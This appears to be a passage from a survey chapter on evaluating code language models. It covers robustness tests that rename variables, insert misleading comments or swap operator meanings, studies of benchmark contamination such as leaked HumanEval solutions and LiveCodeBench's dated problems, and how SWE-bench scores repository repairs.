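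Such rewrites may not preserve meaning for every input. If `guesses` were a Python set, the first version would work and the second would fail, because the items of a set have no positions. Researchers therefore usually run both versions on the benchmark's inputs to check that the outputs match. The second version is also harder to follow because a reader has to track `i`. Renaming doesn't add this difficulty, so a drop in performance after renaming is clearer evidence that a model relies on surface cues than a drop after the other three changes.

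Ahmed, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding What Code Language Models Learned*, tested small CodeBERT-type models by rewriting Java code. They hid a comparison operator and had the model restore it. One function returned true if `a == b` and false otherwise. When they swapped the two branches, the model correctly filled in `!=`. Replacing variable names with neutral ones lowered accuracy by at most about 4%. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the models had learned something about what code computes. However, `if (a != b) return false` is common in Java, so a model could have chosen the operator from the words that follow it.

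### ReCode: rewriting the prompt

CodeXGLUE had already removed names from code search, and *ReCode* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2022) extended the idea to writing code, applying more than 30 kinds of change to the prompts of HumanEval and MBPP. Some changed the description, for example by adding typos or translating it into another language and back. Others changed the function's name or the layout. To test rewrites of the code itself, *ReCode* added the first half of the reference solution to the prompt, then renamed a variable in it, swapped the sides of a comparison, switched between `for` and `while`, or added dead code.

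Small changes to a prompt could turn a correct answer into a wrong one. The model InCoder solved an MBPP problem with the clumsy description "determine whether all the numbers are different from each other are not". When the description became the clearer "see if all numbers differ from each other", it wrote a function that returned the opposite result. Another model, CodeGen, solved a problem about removing lowercase letters when the function was called `remove_lowercase`. When the name was `removeLowercase`, it wrote code that converted the text to lowercase.

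For ReCode, Wang and colleagues made five random versions of every prompt for each kind of change. A model got credit for a problem only if it solved all the versions in a category. The table shows the largest CodeGen model's results on HumanEval. The last two rows start from a higher score because the prompt already contained half of the solution.

| Part of the prompt changed | Original prompt (%) | All changed versions (%) |
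|---|---|---|
| Description | 30.5 | 12.8 |
| Function name | 30.5 | 21.3 |
| Code | 54.9 | 15.9 |
| Layout | 54.9 | 35.4 |

Wang and colleagues infer from such results that models are most sensitive to changes in the code. The scoring rule makes it difficult to compare categories of change. The code category has six kinds of change, so a model had to succeed on up to 30 versions of each problem. If it solved each version 90% of the time, independently, it would solve all 30 only 4% of the time. The categories also contain different numbers of changes, which affects their scores.

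Some of the rewrites changed the meaning. In one description, automatic synonym replacement turned "string" into "chain" and "are at least 4 characters long" into "equal at least 4 character long". Five annotators compared samples of the rewritten prompts with their originals, and in 90% of cases a majority judged the meaning exactly preserved. The models tested date from 2022 or earlier, so ReCode is now more useful for its methods than for its scores.

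### Misleading comments

*CodeCrash* tested surface cues other than names by inserting false statements into 1,279 output-prediction problems from CRUXEval and LiveCodeBench. These were comments that misdescribed what a line does, print statements with similar messages, and plausible but false hints about the program's result. The table gives the average loss in accuracy for 17 models that answered immediately.

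| Change to the program | Loss on CRUXEval (points) | Loss on LiveCodeBench (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral names | 2.4 | 8.2 |
| Neutral names, dead code and more complicated conditions | 13.2 | 15.5 |
| Misleading comments | 12.0 | 16.0 |
| Misleading print statements | 12.3 | 15.0 |
| False hint | 7.1 | 17.8 |

Neutral names did more damage on LiveCodeBench because its functions have meaningful names to lose, whereas every function in CRUXEval is called `f`.

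Comments in real projects are usually true, so it is reasonable for a model to rely on them. The researchers therefore told three models to ignore comments. If the models could do so when told, this should have restored most of their accuracy. Misleading comments had lowered DeepSeek-V3's score on LiveCodeBench from 67.8% to 39.7%, and the instruction raised it only to 41.8%. When the model wrote out its steps, the comments lowered its score from 92.1% to 70.2%, and the instruction raised it to 82.1%. DeepSeek-V3 apparently couldn't ignore the comments without writing out its steps, and even then they had some effect.

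Writing out steps helped most of the other models too. With misleading comments, GPT-4o's score fell by 19% when it answered immediately and by 5% when it reasoned first. But reasoning did not always prevent errors caused by false hints. At its high reasoning setting, o3-mini solved all the original LiveCodeBench problems, but its score fell by 28 points when they contained hints. DeepSeek-R1 lost less than one point and QwQ-32B lost about one, but QwQ-32B wrote more than 32,000 tokens on each of four problems. One of these responses reached the right output early, then questioned it because of the hint, and ended by repeating "Hmm" thousands of times.

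On input prediction, misleading comments slightly raised the average score of models that answered immediately. Many inputs can be correct on this task, and a comment suggesting that a loop does nothing, for example, may lead a model to an easy input that happens to work. A stable score after a change is therefore not always a sign of understanding.

### New inputs for old programs

Spiess and colleagues changed the inputs as well as the programs. They started with CRUXEval and varied each original input the way EvalPlus does, keeping its type. They ran the program on each new input to get the reference answer and kept the 684 programs with ten new inputs that ran normally. They tested 14 models, 11 of them open models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters.

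Their strictest score is the share of programs for which a model gets every output right. For a set of programs P with n inputs each, it is

$$\text{PSR} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\ \prod_{i=1}^{n} c_{p,i}$$

where c is 1 if the model predicts the output of program p on input i correctly, and 0 otherwise. A single wrong answer makes the product 0, so the program earns nothing.

| Model | Original input (%) | New inputs (%) | Every output right (%) |
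|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.10 | 99.36 | 97.16 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 96.78 | 96.61 | 82.75 |
| GPT-5.2 | 99.12 | 79.61 | 56.14 |
| Nemotron 14B | 67.25 | 65.06 | 33.48 |
| Qwen2.5 Instruct 7B | 40.94 | 41.81 | 16.81 |
| Nemotron 7B | 46.20 | 43.26 | 4.39 |

Most models did about as well on the new inputs as on the old ones, so the new inputs were not much harder in themselves. GPT-5.2's score, however, fell by almost 20 points.

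The last column shows how the errors are distributed. If GPT-5.2 had a 79.61% chance of getting each new input right, independently of the others, it would get all ten right for 0.7961^10, or about 10%, of the programs. It did so for 56%, so its errors clustered in certain programs. In the other 44%, it got nearly five of the ten outputs wrong on average, as one would expect if it could follow some programs and not others. The two small models at the bottom of the table have similar accuracy on new inputs, but Qwen2.5 was reliable on about four times as many programs as Nemotron 7B.

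Spiess and colleagues then kept the original inputs and rewrote the programs. One set of rewrites swapped operands and blocks, exchanged loop types and added dead code. The other replaced the programs' names with natural but unrelated ones that were common in 50 popular Python projects. GPT-5.2 fell from 99.24% to 76.40% on the first set and 75.75% on the second. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 99.24% to 95.79% and 98.37%, and GPT-5 Nano from 97.20% to 87.92% and 93.88%. The latter two models lost more from the structural changes than from the new names, perhaps because the restructured programs take more work to follow.

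They also counted the decisions in each run, meaning every check of a loop or condition. Across all the models, accuracy was 58.5% on runs with the fewest decisions and 33.7% on runs with more than 27. Only Gemini 3 Pro did not get worse as the number of decisions rose.

### Why GPT-5.2's score fell

Memorisation is an obvious possible explanation for the lower scores on changed items. CRUXEval has been public since 2024, and a model that had memorised the published outputs would do well on the original items but fall back to its real ability after any change. GPT-5.2's results fit this explanation, because every change to the input, names or structure lowered its score to between 75% and 80%.

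A further experiment makes the account less convincing. Spiess and colleagues repeated the test on the same programs and inputs, but with a longer prompt that told the model to track types and consider run-time errors.

| GPT-5.2, correct outputs (%) | Published prompt | Longer prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | 99.12 | 76.17 |
| New inputs | 79.61 | 75.98 |

With the longer prompt, the original inputs had almost no advantage over the new ones. A model that had memorised the answers should still have known most of them, unless its recall depended on the exact wording of the published prompt. That is possible, because the prompt is also public, but it is a much narrower claim than ordinary memorisation. Part of the fall came instead from GPT-5.2 wrongly predicting an error in about 4% of the cases it had been getting right.

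The models' settings may matter more. Spiess and colleagues used each provider's default configuration, arguing that developers rarely change it, and they don't report how much reasoning the defaults allowed. The prompt also told models to output only the answer. If GPT-5.2 reasoned little or not at all by default, a score between 75% and 80% would be unsurprising. In *CodeCrash*, GPT-4o scored 71% at predicting CRUXEval's outputs when it answered immediately, while the reasoning models scored between 93% and 98%. A difference in default settings could also explain why GPT-5 Nano, a smaller and older model, did so much better than GPT-5.2 on the new inputs. Spiess and colleagues suggest instead that GPT-5 Nano is a compressed version of GPT-5 and that compression made it more robust, but they have no direct evidence of how OpenAI made it.

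But a lack of reasoning can't explain the 99.12%, because a model that answers immediately would be unlikely to score that high unless it remembered the answers. Either GPT-5.2 recalled them when it saw the published prompt, or something about that run differed from the others. Repeating the experiment at a fixed, stated reasoning level would help settle this. Until then, the fall is good evidence that 99% overstated how reliably GPT-5.2 predicted outputs under these conditions, but weak evidence about what it could do with time to reason.

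The prompt had its largest effect on a separate set of more than 800 new inputs that made programs stop with an exception, Python's term for a run-time error such as adding a number to a string. The published prompt tells the model to give the output as a value and doesn't mention exceptions. With that prompt, GPT-5.2 named the right exception in 14.77% of cases and Gemini 3 Pro in 48.56%. After Spiess and colleagues added an instruction about exceptions and an example, the scores rose to 80.58% and 98.20% respectively. Most of the failures under the published prompt therefore came from how the models read the task, and results from that prompt alone would have been misleading about their understanding of errors.

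### Swapping Python's built-in functions

None of these experiments change the rules of the programming language. A model trained on millions of Python programs can rely on `len` giving a length and `+` adding numbers. If such rules change, what the model learned conflicts with what the code does.

Python allows a program to redefine its own built-in functions. Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, used this in prompts such as the following:

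```python
len, print = print, len

def print_len(x):
    "Print the length of x"
```

The first line swaps the names `len` and `print`, so `print(x)` now returns the length of `x` and `len(x)` displays `x`. The function should therefore continue with `len(print(x))`, although almost every Python programmer would normally write `print(len(x))`.

Miceli-Barone and colleagues took 1,000 functions from public GitHub projects and added code to each that swapped two built-in functions, such as `len` and `print`. They then compared the probabilities that models gave to the original code, which the swap had made wrong, and to a corrected version. Every model gave the original code the higher probability in every case, and in some families, including GPT-3, the gap was wider for larger models. This test is somewhat unfair, because the models had learned to predict what people write, and people almost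 never write `len(print(x))`. The researchers therefore also asked chat models to choose the correct version from the two. Claude models chose correctly in 10% to 18% of cases, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in less than 4%. Guessing would give 50%, so the models were following the usual meanings of the names rather than choosing at random.

These models date from 2023 and have no reasoning mode. Their results show how strong the habit can be, but not whether current models have it.

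### Supplying a new set of rules

*LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* introduced PLSemanticsBench, which gives a model the complete rules of a small C-like language in formal notation. One rule, for example, defines the result of `+` on two numbers as their sum. One altered version of the rules swaps the meanings of `+` and `-`, `*` and `/`, and `<` and `>`, so `7 + 2` is 5. Another replaces the operators and keywords with letters from the ancient Caucasian Albanian script, for which a model should have few learned associations.

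One task is to predict the final values of a program's variables. Each range in the table covers two notations for the rules.

| Programs and model | Ordinary rules (%) | Swapped operators (%) | Unfamiliar symbols (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99–100 | 97–98 | 94–100 |
| Short, GPT-5 Mini | 99–100 | 79 | 94–99 |
| Short, QwQ-32B | 98 | 7–71 | 82–86 |
| Long, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69 | 26–39 | 47–49 |
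| Long, GPT-5 Mini | 51–55 | 14–17 | 23 |

People wrote the short programs, which have a median of 19 lines. A random generator produced the long ones, with a median of 794.

On the short programs, most models found swapped operators harder than unfamiliar symbols. Both versions require a model to look up the rules, but only swapped operators have familiar meanings that lead to a wrong answer. Models without a reasoning mode almost always gave that answer. GPT-4o Mini, prompted to write out its steps, scored 78% with ordinary rules in one notation and 2% with swapped operators. Most models could match the rules with English descriptions almost perfectly in a separate test, so difficulty reading the rules can't explain this. QwQ-32B's results are harder to interpret, because it scored 71% with one notation and 7% with the other, although the two sets of rules define the same language.

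Gemini 2.5 Pro is a clear exception to the claim in the paper's title. Its score barely fell on the short programs, so at least one model in 2025 could set aside the usual meaning of `+` when the rules changed it. Its low score on the long programs with swapped operators may come from occasional slips. A typical run takes about 190 steps, and a model that made a mistake in one step out of 200 would complete it without an error only 39% of the time.

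### PrEx: valid or invalid?

The same research group developed a task with a much shorter answer. Marinov, Thimmaiah and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics*, gave models a program with the language's formal rules and had them decide whether it would run normally or stop with an error. If it would stop, the model also had to name the rule responsible. The benchmark, PrEx, has 491 valid programs and five faulty copies of each, one for each kind of error:

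- a `break` outside a loop
- a `continue` outside a loop
- a division by zero
- a remainder after division by zero
- a variable used before its declaration

They tested open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. The table shows results for one of the strongest, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model that DeepSeek trained to reason. The ranges again cover the two notations.

| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B, correct answers (%) | Ordinary rules | Swapped operators | Unfamiliar symbols |
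|---|---|---|---|
| Short programs by people | 98–99 | 71–77 | 88–98 |
| Long generated programs | 89–90 | 57–58 | 57–68 |

Marinov and colleagues conclude that models fall back on what they learned in training instead of applying the rules they are given. The results on short programs support this, but the fallback may be quite narrow. Of the five errors, only division by zero involves an operator whose meaning was swapped. In the swapped language `*` means division, so the faulty programs contain `* 0`, which is harmless under the usual rules. A model that applied every other rule perfectly but still read `*` as multiplication would miss this error and lose a sixth of its score, or about 17 points. The strongest models lost between 18 and 27 points on the short programs, so this misreading could account for much of the loss. Marinov and colleagues did find that accuracy on division by zero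 fell under the swapped rules.

Across all the PrEx models, unfamiliar symbols lowered scores on the short programs more than swapped operators did, with a median loss of 32 points against 19. This differs from the PLSemanticsBench results, and the choice of errors also helps to explain why. Two of the five errors depend on recognising `break` and `continue`, which the unfamiliar symbols replace but the swapped operators leave unchanged.

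Some answers were wrong only in the rule number they cited. For example, DeepSeek-Qwen 32B identified a modulo by zero in a five-line program, but its answer counted as an error because it cited rule 24 instead of rule 23. The strongest models more often erred by classifying a faulty short program as valid.

There are no published results on either benchmark for the leading models of late 2026. Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on short programs suggest that those models would handle swapped operators well in programs of that length, and long programs would be a more informative test.

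### Altered rules as a check on probes

Jin and Rinard also used altered rules, but only to check the probes that read the robot's state from their small model's hidden states. They never gave the model these rules. New probes trained on altered command meanings did worse than the original probes, which suggests that the hidden states held more than the program's text.

The size of the drop depended on how far the rules had changed. One alternative swapped "turn left" and "turn right". In a more drastic one, "turn right" moved the robot forward, "move" turned it left, and the other commands changed too. A probe with one hidden layer scored 79.1% for the real rules, 76.7% with left and right swapped, and 66.7% for the drastic alternative. The first gap is small because swapping left and right mostly mirrors the robot's path, which makes the new path easy to derive from the real one. The gap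 also widened as the model got better at writing correct programs. With a larger probe, the scores were closer together, at 82.3%, 80.6% and 76.1%, which suggests that a powerful enough probe can do much of the translation between rules itself.

Jin and Rinard also tested whether the hidden states contained information about commands that the model had not yet written, but the evidence for this is weaker. The larger probe predicted the robot's state two commands ahead with 77.3% accuracy, but assuming that the state would not change gave 75.6%. For one command ahead, that assumption was more accurate than the probe.

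Jin and Rinard's main result shows that predicting text can lead a model to represent what programs do, which correct answers alone could not establish. The result also affects how to interpret the failures on PLSemanticsBench and PrEx. They treat a close link between a model's hidden states and the real rules as evidence that the model has learned those rules. A model that keeps adding when `+` means subtraction may have learned the ordinary meaning of `+` in this way. Its failure shows that it can't set that meaning aside on request, but it could still have a good understanding of programs in which `+` adds.

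## Benchmark answers in the training data

Changing an item can suggest that a model had memorised the original answer, but not how the answer reached its training data. Contamination can raise a score a good deal. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to 30% of a benchmark's items and can solve 60% of the rest. Its score is

$$0.3 \times 100\% + 0.7 \times 60\% = 72\%$$

A second model that has seen none of the answers and solves 65% of the items is better at programming but scores seven points lower than the first. The calculation assumes that a model reproduces every answer it has memorised. An answer that merely appears in the training data often has a weaker effect on the score.

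### How the answers get there

Benchmark answers enter training data most directly through public repositories. Matton, Sherborne and colleagues (2024), in *On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets*, searched GitHub for the HumanEval prompts. Every prompt appeared at least 43 times, with a median of 99, and many of the hits were exact duplicates. Developers who train a model on GitHub code will collect these copies unless they filter them out.

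Benchmarks and training data can also share a source. Many benchmark problems come from LeetCode, a website with programming exercises and contests, and its users post their solutions in public repositories.

Paraphrased benchmark problems are harder to detect than exact copies. One HumanEval problem is to add the numbers from 1 to n. CodeAlpaca, a set of about 20,000 training exercises generated by an OpenAI model, contains the same problem, reworded and solved with a loop. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (Yang, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) reports 21 rephrased HumanEval problems in CodeAlpaca, or 12.8% of the benchmark. The OpenAI model may have been repeating HumanEval, or it may have produced the same exercises independently, because the number of short, self-contained exercises is limited.

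Matton and colleagues point out that the distinction matters little if the training data covers most problems of a certain type, since a high score then doesn't show that a model can solve unfamiliar ones. When they added the synthetic dataset evol-instruct to the training of Cohere's Command R, its HumanEval score rose by 9% and its MBPP score by 2%. Its score on LBPP, a set of 161 new problems they had commissioned, did not change. WizardCoder, which gained on HumanEval but not on CRUXEval, was also trained on evol-instruct data.

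Testing a commercial model can leak a benchmark's prompts, because researchers send them to the developer, who may later train on a sample of customers' requests.

### Searching the training data

When the training data is public, the simplest check is to search it for long stretches of text from the benchmark. For GPT-4, OpenAI counted a shared run of 50 characters as contamination. This kind of search misses copies with small changes, such as renamed variables. Yang and colleagues found that a search for ten-word overlaps caught every exact copy of a HumanEval problem in their test but none of the rephrased ones.

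To measure how much copies of benchmark problems that contamination checks miss could matter, researchers used a language model to rephrase the HumanEval problems and solutions, then trained two sizes of Code Llama on the rephrased versions.

| HumanEval, pass@1 (%) | Code Llama 7B | Code Llama 13B |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 32.9 | 36.0 |
| After training on rephrased Python | 67.7 | 81.1 |
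| After training on translations into C | 45.7 | 48.2 |
| After training on translations into five languages | 59.8 | 67.1 |

After training on rephrased Python versions of the test problems, the 13B model scored higher than the 67.0% that Yang and colleagues report for GPT-4. But they trained the models on these problems deliberately. In ordinary training data, a few rephrased problems are scattered among millions of files and probably have a much smaller effect.

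A search can also compare the structure of programs, ignoring names and layout. Riddell, Ni and Cohan combined this with a text search in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models* (2024). For each reference solution to a HumanEval or MBPP problem, they found the 500 passages in the training data with the most similar text. They then used the plagiarism detector Dolos to compare the structure of these passages with that of the solution, and kept the higher of the two similarity scores.

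Text and structural similarity checks each find copies that the other misses. One MBPP solution appeared in the training data with a comment sign in front of every line. Its text similarity was 91 out of 100, but its structural similarity was 0 because Dolos, the tool used to compare structure, ignores comments. Structural checks can also produce false matches. A function that counts the numbers in a list that are at least 0 got a perfect structural similarity score when compared with one that counts the numbers that are at most 0.

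Riddell and colleagues searched parts of two public datasets and found perfect matches for 12.2% of HumanEval solutions in the Pile and 18.9% in the Stack. For MBPP, the figures were 3.6% and 20.8%. The Stack's data had already gone through a text filter meant to remove both benchmarks.

StarCoderBase, a 15.5-billion-parameter model trained on the Stack, solved 71.2% of the 104 MBPP problems with a perfect match in that dataset and 33.8% of the others. To check whether the matched problems were easier, Riddell and colleagues looked at CodeGen-NL, a model trained on the Pile, which contained matches for only two of the 104. CodeGen-NL solved 11.5% of the 104, compared with 19.6% of all the MBPP problems, which is good evidence that seeing the solutions helped StarCoderBase. StarCoderBase scored 41.6% on the full set, so the matched problems raised its score by about eight points.

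The evidence for HumanEval is weaker. Removing the matched problems lowered StarCoderBase's score from 30.5% to 22.6%, but those problems may have been easier, since very simple functions are both common in public code and easy to write. CodeGen-NL can't serve as a comparison because most of the problems with a match in the Pile also had one in the Stack.

A model can fail a problem even when its training data contains many similar solutions. One MBPP problem is to add n, n − 2, n − 4 and so on, down to the last positive number. Similar solutions appeared at least ten times in StarCoderBase's training data, but the model wrote a function that added every whole number below n. The code in the training data may have lacked a description that connected it to this problem.

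### A survey of 83 benchmarks

In *LessLeak-Bench*, Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues (2025) compared 83 software engineering benchmarks with the training data of the open model StarCoder. A program flagged pairs of benchmark items and training files with similar text. Two annotators then judged each pair, and a third settled disagreements. On average, 4.8% of a Python benchmark's items had leaked into the training data, compared with 2.8% for Java and 0.7% for C or C++.

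Two datasets raise these averages considerably. QuixBugs, a set of 40 faulty Python programs, had leaked completely because StarCoder's training data included a copy of its repository. Without it, the Python average would be about 2.0%. In BigCloneBench, 508 of the 912 items examined (55.7%) had leaked. Without that dataset, the Java average would be about 0.7%.

The BigCloneBench figure overstates the problem. Nearly all the leaked items came from one repository, which contained the Java code. In clone detection, the reference answer is a label for a pair of methods, and a model doesn't learn that label by seeing the methods. Wrong labels are a more serious problem for this dataset.

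A contamination rate is hard to interpret without knowing how it was measured. Zhou and colleagues found leaks for only 1.8% of HumanEval and 0.4% of MBPP, far below the figures Riddell and colleagues report for closely related data. The main reason is probably that Zhou's team compared each item with a whole file. Their program divided the number of distinct word pairs two texts share by the number of distinct word pairs in the two combined, and flagged results above 0.7. If a leaked function has 50 word pairs and the file containing it has 500, the result is at most 50/500 = 0.1, so the program misses the leak. Riddell and colleagues avoided this by searching for passages as long as the solution, but some of their matches are coincidences. The true rates for StarCoder's data probably lie between the two sets of figures. *MHPP* (2024) used another detection tool and classed 65.4% of MBPP's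 test problems as contaminated, finding many of them on public websites such as GeeksforGeeks.

To estimate the effect of leakage on scores, Zhou and colleagues tested StarCoder-7B on APPS, a collection of problems from coding websites. The model solved 4.4% of the leaked problems on the first attempt and 0.9% of the others. They emphasise this 4.9-fold difference, but the percentages would fit a leaked set of just 45 problems, six of which the model solved at least once in three attempts. They also didn't check whether the leaked problems were easier. The low success rate on leaked problems shows that StarCoder-7B had not memorised most of them well enough to reproduce a working solution.

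### When the training data is secret

Most leading developers don't publish their training data, so outside researchers have to look for signs of memorisation in a model's behaviour. One method is to cut a benchmark item short and have the model continue it. For example, one HumanEval problem defines a string as "happy" if it has at least three characters and every three consecutive letters are different. Matton and colleagues gave a commercial model the function's name, `is_happy`, and the start of the description, stopping before the definition. The model supplied both conditions, which it was unlikely to have guessed.

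A model may recall only part of a problem's description. Another problem is to count the uppercase vowels at even positions in a string. The model completed its description with "uppercase vowels" but left out the positions. Yang and colleagues add that the test can mislead, because a model may complete a predictable description it has never seen, and a model trained on paraphrases may fail to reproduce the original wording.

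*The Fault in our Stars* (2024) used a clone detector to compare models' HumanEval answers with the stored solutions, and treated a match as a sign that the model had probably memorised the solution. But many HumanEval problems have an obvious short solution that different programmers would write in nearly the same way, so a model could match it without having memorised it. The method would also miss a model that had memorised a different published solution.

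A third method uses perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to a model. Text that a model saw in training should have lower perplexity. Zhou and colleagues tested this on 1,300 items, half of which had leaked. Among the items with the lowest perplexity, usually 40% to 50% had leaked, so the method did no better than chance.

Developers can also screen their own models for memorisation. Ganhotra (2026) notes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that Anthropic's screens flagged some SWE-bench problems for Claude Opus 4.7, and that OpenAI gave leakage as one reason for abandoning SWE-bench Verified.

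### EvoEval: altered HumanEval problems

A model that has memorised an answer should do worse when a change to the problem makes that answer wrong. *Top Leaderboard Ranking = Top Coding Proficiency, Always?* (Xia, Deng and Zhang, 2024) introduced EvoEval, a benchmark made by using GPT-4 to alter HumanEval problems. GPT-4 also wrote the solutions and tests, and the researchers checked every problem by hand. Five sets of 100 problems require new solutions, and two sets of 164 only reword the originals. The table shows how far the average score of 51 models fell on the first five sets, as a percentage of their HumanEval score.

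| Set | Change to the problem | Average fall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult | More or less common requirements | 58.7 |
| Creative | An unusual story or setting | 50.2 |
| Combine | Two problems merged into one | 78.1 |
| Tool use | A new problem with helper functions supplied | 4.9 |
| Subtle | One small detail changed | 5.0 |

Scores fell by an average of 39.4%, and Xia and colleagues suggest that leaked answers had inflated some HumanEval scores. But several of the sets are deliberately harder, so a model with no memorised answers would also do worse on them.

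The Subtle set is a fairer test because its problems are about as difficult as the originals. In one, the model has to count only the lowercase vowels in a string instead of all of them. Scores were 5.0% lower than on HumanEval as a whole, but this understates the effect because the 100 problems chosen for alteration were easier than the rest. Scores were 24.0% lower than on the original versions of those 100 problems. Memorised answers could explain this drop, but a model that had never seen HumanEval might also count capital vowels, because most vowel-counting programs do.

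Rewording had much less effect. Models trained to follow instructions scored 3.4% lower with longer descriptions and 4.0% lower with shorter ones, while base models improved slightly. HumanEval's exact wording therefore contributed little to most scores. Memorised solutions could still have contributed, since a model that recognises a reworded problem can reproduce the stored answer.

Scores on entirely new problems can also be lower because the problems are harder. GPT-4o scored 63% on LBPP, compared with 90% on HumanEval, but LBPP's writers had instructions to find problems that a strong model couldn't solve. Matton and colleagues also found that Mistral Large fell from first place on HumanEval to fifth on LBPP, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from third to first. A harder test could lower every score without changing the order, so the new ranking is somewhat better evidence than the lower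 scores that HumanEval had favoured certain models, although some models may just be better at hard problems. Other factors can lower a score even when difficulty stays about the same, as happened to GPT-5.2 on changed CRUXEval inputs.

### LiveCodeBench: problems with dates

A model can't have been trained on a problem written after its developers collected the training data. *LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) takes problems from programming contests on LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces and records the date of each contest. It tests each model only on problems published after the model's training cutoff, the date its training data ends. If the developer hasn't published a cutoff, it uses the model's release date.

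The original collection had 511 problems from May 2023 to May 2024, with an average of 17 tests each. It supports four tasks:

- Code generation: write a program that solves the problem.
- Self-repair: correct a failed program, given the error message or a failed test.
- Code execution: predict the output of a finished program.
- Test output prediction: work out the correct output from the problem's description, without seeing a program.

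In the code execution task, a model predicts a program's output, as in CRUXEval, but the programs are ones that people submitted to LeetCode. Jain and colleagues left out programs that needed long calculations and kept 479 items from 85 problems. Models that scored higher on code generation also tended to score higher on code execution, with a correlation of 0.89.

Some models did much worse on problems published after their training cutoff. The base version of DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter code model solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 and almost none from September, the month DeepSeek released its models. GPT-4o also did worse on LeetCode problems published after its cutoff in late 2023. Codestral scored 36.5% on problems up to January 2024 and 28.3% on later ones.

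Harder contests could also produce such drops, but GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 and several other models showed no comparable fall over the same months. DeepSeek's and GPT-4o's results on AtCoder problems stayed fairly stable, which suggests that their training data contained more LeetCode solutions than AtCoder ones. The size of any monthly change is uncertain because the collection averages only about 18 LeetCode problems per month. DeepSeek's developers had noticed unusually high scores on the July and August contests and acknowledged that contamination was possible.

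LiveCodeBench also suggests that some models had specialised in problems like those in HumanEval. The smallest DeepSeek model trained to follow instructions solved 59.8% of HumanEval+ but only 26.3% of LiveCodeBench's easy problems. Many other open models with extra training showed a similar gap, while base models and commercial models did about equally well on both. The gap could come from leaked answers or from training on many similar exercises.

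Recording when each problem was published helps guard against contamination only while a benchmark's makers keep adding problems. According to systems-analysis.ru, the latest official release of *LiveCodeBench* in July 2026 was still version 6, with 1,055 problems from May 2023 to April 2025. Many models released in 2026 probably have later training cutoffs, so no official problem would be certain to be new to them. The leaderboard run by Vals AI, a company that tests models, lists Claude Fable 5.1 first with 90.52% on September 1, 2026, followed by Claude Fable 5 with 89.78% and Gemini 3.8 Flash with 89.48%. Vals AI no longer runs the benchmark on new models because the scores are so close to the maximum. Contamination may have contributed to these scores, but the strongest models would probably do well on new problems of this difficulty too.

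*LiveCodeBench Pro* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) is a separate benchmark from LiveCodeBench, with harder problems. The problems come from Codeforces and two international programming competitions, and the team keeps adding more.

### New problems on demand

Researchers can also generate new problems without waiting for the next contest. Xia and colleagues joined pairs of HumanEval problems so that the output of the first becomes the input of the second. For example, one problem is to add two numbers, and another is to multiply the odd digits of a number. For the inputs 15 and 18, the combined problem's answer is 9, because 15 + 18 = 33 and 3 × 3 = 9. Running the two stored solutions in sequence gives the reference answer.

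In a random sample of 1,074 problems that each combine two HumanEval problems, GPT-4 had solved both parts separately in 1,018 cases. It solved 75.2% of those combinations. For GPT-4 Turbo, the share was only 47.2%, although the two models' HumanEval scores were almost equal. The combined problems evidently test something that the original scores don't show. However, they don't entirely remove the effect of contamination, because a model that recalls both solutions only has to connect them.

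New problems also make scores harder to compare. A model that solves 75% of such problems in the long run will typically score about four points above or below that on a random set of 100, so a small gap between two models tested on different sets may be due to chance. Giving every model the same new set solves this, but researchers have to retest the older models each time, and some may no longer be available. They could keep one set permanently, but once it is public, its answers can enter the training data of later models.

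## Repairing and explaining whole repositories

Developers usually work in a repository, which holds all of a project's files and the record of changes to them. SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a coding agent can repair one. Its problems come from 12 open-source Python projects, whose developers had already fixed each problem.

### From an issue to a verdict

On the website GitHub, a user reports a fault in an issue, and a developer answers with a pull request, a proposed set of changes that often includes new tests. SWE-bench gives the agent the text of the issue and a snapshot of the repository from before the fix. The agent returns a patch, which lists the lines to add and remove. A program then applies the patch and runs two sets of tests:

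- Fail-to-pass tests fail on the original code and should pass once the fault is gone.
- Pass-to-pass tests pass both before and after the developers' fix, so a failure means that the patch has broken something else.

The agent doesn't see the tests that came with the fix, and it solves the problem only if every test passes.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) includes an example from Django, a framework for building websites. A method called `authenticate` was querying the database even when it had no username to look up. Django's developers added the third and fourth lines here:

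```python
if username is None:
    username = kwargs.get(UserModel.USERNAME_FIELD)
if username is None or password is None:
    return
try:
    user = UserModel._default_manager.get_by_natural_key(username)
```

The last line looks the user up in the database, and the new lines stop the method before it gets there. The new lines must come after the first two because some sites identify users by email address, and their code may supply the address as `email` instead of `username`. The first two lines find the address in that case, so a check placed before them would reject a valid login.

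Many of the original SWE-bench problems had vague descriptions or unfair tests. OpenAI therefore had software engineers review 1,699 of the benchmark's problems, with three engineers per problem, and kept 500. According to *Autonomous Code Review* (2026), the review found at least one quality issue in 68.3% of the sample. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents the smaller set as a more reliable test.

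### What a solved issue shows

An issue typically describes a symptom, and the agent has to find the code responsible, work out how it behaves and change it without breaking the rest of the project. In the Django example, the agent has to notice that a username can arrive in two ways. This looks like a more demanding test of understanding than stating what a five-line function returns.

But an agent can also resolve an issue with less understanding. The Django issue names the method, so a text search finds it. If the agent puts the check in the wrong place, one of the project's existing tests may fail, and the agent can move the check and try again without knowing why the first version was wrong. An agent that can run code has less need to predict what the code will do. This may be one reason training on execution traces improved output prediction but left scores on SWE-bench Verified unchanged.

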